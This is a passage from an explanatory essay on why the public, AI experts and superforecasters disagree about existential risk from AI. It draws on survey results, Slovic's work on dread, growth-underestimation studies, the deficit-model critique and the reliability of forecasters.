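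The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93%, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96%. The share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates of the risk.

How much people moved depended on what they had heard before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
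|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row is weak evidence, because its 20% is only two people out of ten. The remaining participant, who had not heard any of the arguments before, also went up.

The newcomers' shift fits the idea that hearing the arguments makes people worry. But before the talk, people who were already familiar with the subject didn't give significantly different estimates from those who weren't. Everyone there had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, so the newcomers weren't very typical of people new to the subject.

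The study had no control group, such as people who heard a sceptic's talk or a lecture on something else. Some of the audience may have given higher answers because they had just listened to Soares and could guess what the survey was for. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. Kestin and Soares openly discuss the self-selected audience and the social pressure, but they were studying their own event, and Soares runs an institute that wants people to worry more about AI.

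Arguments have much less effect on people who already have a view. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters debated for four months with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views, according to the journal account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). People's first encounter with the arguments may matter a good deal and later ones very little. If so, familiarity would better explain why newcomers change their minds than why experts disagree.

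### Dread and distance

People judge a danger by its qualities as well as its likelihood. From the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two recurring clusters of qualities, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when dangers seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed, and unfamiliarity is high when they are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. In one of these studies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed annual deaths much more closely, ranked it twentieth.

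An AI that escapes control would score very high on both, so we would expect the public to be more concerned than technical experts even when it doesn't think harm is more likely. The surveys fit this well. The public gives a major AI-driven harm event a lower probability than the experts do, but is much more pessimistic about AI. However, none of these surveys measured dread, and other explanations fit the same results. For example, someone who expects to lose their job to AI has a reason for pessimism unrelated to disasters.

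Slovic didn't think the public was irrational for judging risks differently from experts. People care whether they chose a risk and who profits from it, which a count of deaths doesn't measure. Experts also have no such count for human extinction, because it has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. That suggests their estimates reflected a general outlook on danger, in addition to anything they knew about AI.

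People pay less attention to a danger that seems remote and abstract than to one that is close, even if the remote one is worse. That would help explain why few of the voters who expect AI to drive humanity extinct name it as a top issue. But AI researchers also name misuse and misinformation before extinction. If this tendency leads both groups to rank extinction lower, it can't explain why they differ.

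### Fast growth

People tend to underestimate accelerating growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed this in 1975 with an imaginary pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Continuing the pattern for five more years gives about 22,000, but most people guessed far too low. If people make the same mistake about AI, those who underestimate its progress would probably worry less about it.

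The public does expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Yet all three groups forecast similar task lengths for the end of 2026, between 3 and 3.5 hours. The best model managed about 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, so the public's two medians imply a doubling in eight months and then more than ten years to go from three hours to eight. This looks a lot like the mistake people made with the pollution index, though some respondents may have expected progress to stall.

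The public expects the slowest progress but is the least optimistic about AI's effect on the country, while the superforecasters expect the fastest progress and are the most optimistic. Expecting slow progress may help explain why the public sees a major harm event as less likely, but it can't explain the public's greater concern.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about how AI would affect economic growth than about when advanced AI would arrive. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, says that both groups expected advanced AI within decades, the experts by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger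 considers this disagreement a key mechanism behind their different views of the risk. People who expect society to absorb AI gradually also expect that there will be time to make AI safe.

### Distrust of the messengers

Many commenters in September 2026 rejected the warnings because they came from AI companies and their staff. But distrust does not appear to lead to dismissal in general, since adults and experts had very different levels of concern despite nearly the same level of distrust. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of adults and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly.

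Distrust of AI companies can lower or raise people's concern about AI. Someone who thinks a company lies may ignore its warnings, but may also be more afraid of what it is building. Experts' distrust varies with where they work, as 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in business.

Trust in particular messengers explains more about divisions *within* the public, such as the split between liberals and conservatives in September 2026. That split is hard to explain by the arguments alone, since both groups could read the same warnings.

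### Do sceptics just need more information?

Loakman and Lin conclude that practitioners should engage more with people outside the industry, and that the public needs to become better informed about AI. Safety advocates often make a similar assumption, that sceptics would worry if they read the research. Science communication scholars call this assumption the deficit model. It attributes disagreement with experts to a lack of knowledge, which experts can fix by explaining.

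The sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, is one of the best-known criticisms. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident left radioactive fallout on the hills, scientists predicted that restrictions on selling sheep would last about three weeks, but they lasted for years. Officials also gave advice that ignored how hill farming works. The farmers therefore had good reasons to doubt the scientists, and teaching them about radiation would not have removed those reasons. More information can also divide people. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012 that the Americans with the most scientific knowledge weren't the most worried about climate change, and were the most divided along cultural lines.

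The evidence on AI does little to support the deficit model. About 30% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers didn't differ significantly from the other respondents'. Biały and colleagues conclude from their review that attitudes to AI also depend on culture, ethics and people's relationships with institutions. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement the following year, and the difference is probably not due to the students knowing less.

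It is also unclear whether more information would make the public more or less worried. Learning how AI works might make the public more like the conference experts, who are less worried, while reading safety research might make it more like the safety leaders, who are more worried. Some disagreements also aren't about facts. An illustrator may understand how AI is trained and still object to the use of copyrighted work. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train AI on such work without the owner's consent.

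Information can still help, even if the critics are right. The Harvard newcomers did respond to arguments. Clear explanations work best for correcting factual errors, such as the belief that scientists have proved AI uncontrollable.

### How much weight should experts get?

People who can't assess an argument themselves have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested looking at whether other experts agree, what interests each expert has, and, most importantly, how often each has been right before. Experts disagree about existential risk from AI, most of them have interests of some kind, and none has a track record on the question.

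Disagreement among experts extends beyond a few outliers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked why AI experts should be expected to foresee AI progress when political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study. It answered that technological progress is often quite regular, and that averaging many people's predictions removes some of their errors. Both points help with forecasts of AI capabilities, but there is no past series of AI catastrophes to extrapolate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive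 proxies". Forecasters wait decades to learn whether they were right, and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term one are hard to find.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them, and both had beaten a group of educated members of the public, though both had underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to trust either group over a random commenter on questions about the next few years. But Karger and colleagues found that the third of participants who were most worried about AI and the third who were least worried had made similar short-run forecasts, so the accuracy of those forecasts can't show who is right about the risk by 2100.

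*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless sides with the superforecasters, partly because the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe. It also cites evidence from past forecasts, which it calls scant. In one survey, for example, superforecasters gave better ranges than academics for the effects of development programmes two to nine years later, but predicting those effects is very different from predicting the behaviour of a machine that has not been built. Karger is more cautious and warns that the true risk may lie outside the range of both groups' answers.

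Expert opinion deserves more weight on the parts of the question where experts get feedback. AI researchers can see whether a training method produces deception, and superforecasters have practice at not overestimating a probability because a story is vivid, but neither skill is enough to know the chance of extinction.

Policymakers may still need a number. In the tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2%. Karger imagines a government that wants to keep this risk below 5%. It would have to act if it believed the experts but not if it believed the superforecasters. Averaging the two forecasts could support either decision, because the ordinary average is 7% and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 4.9%.

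Which group is right matters less for deciding whether to fund safety research than for deciding whether to halt AI development, which would cost far more. Even at a 2% risk, the expected loss is at least 16 million lives, which would justify a good deal of spending on safety research.
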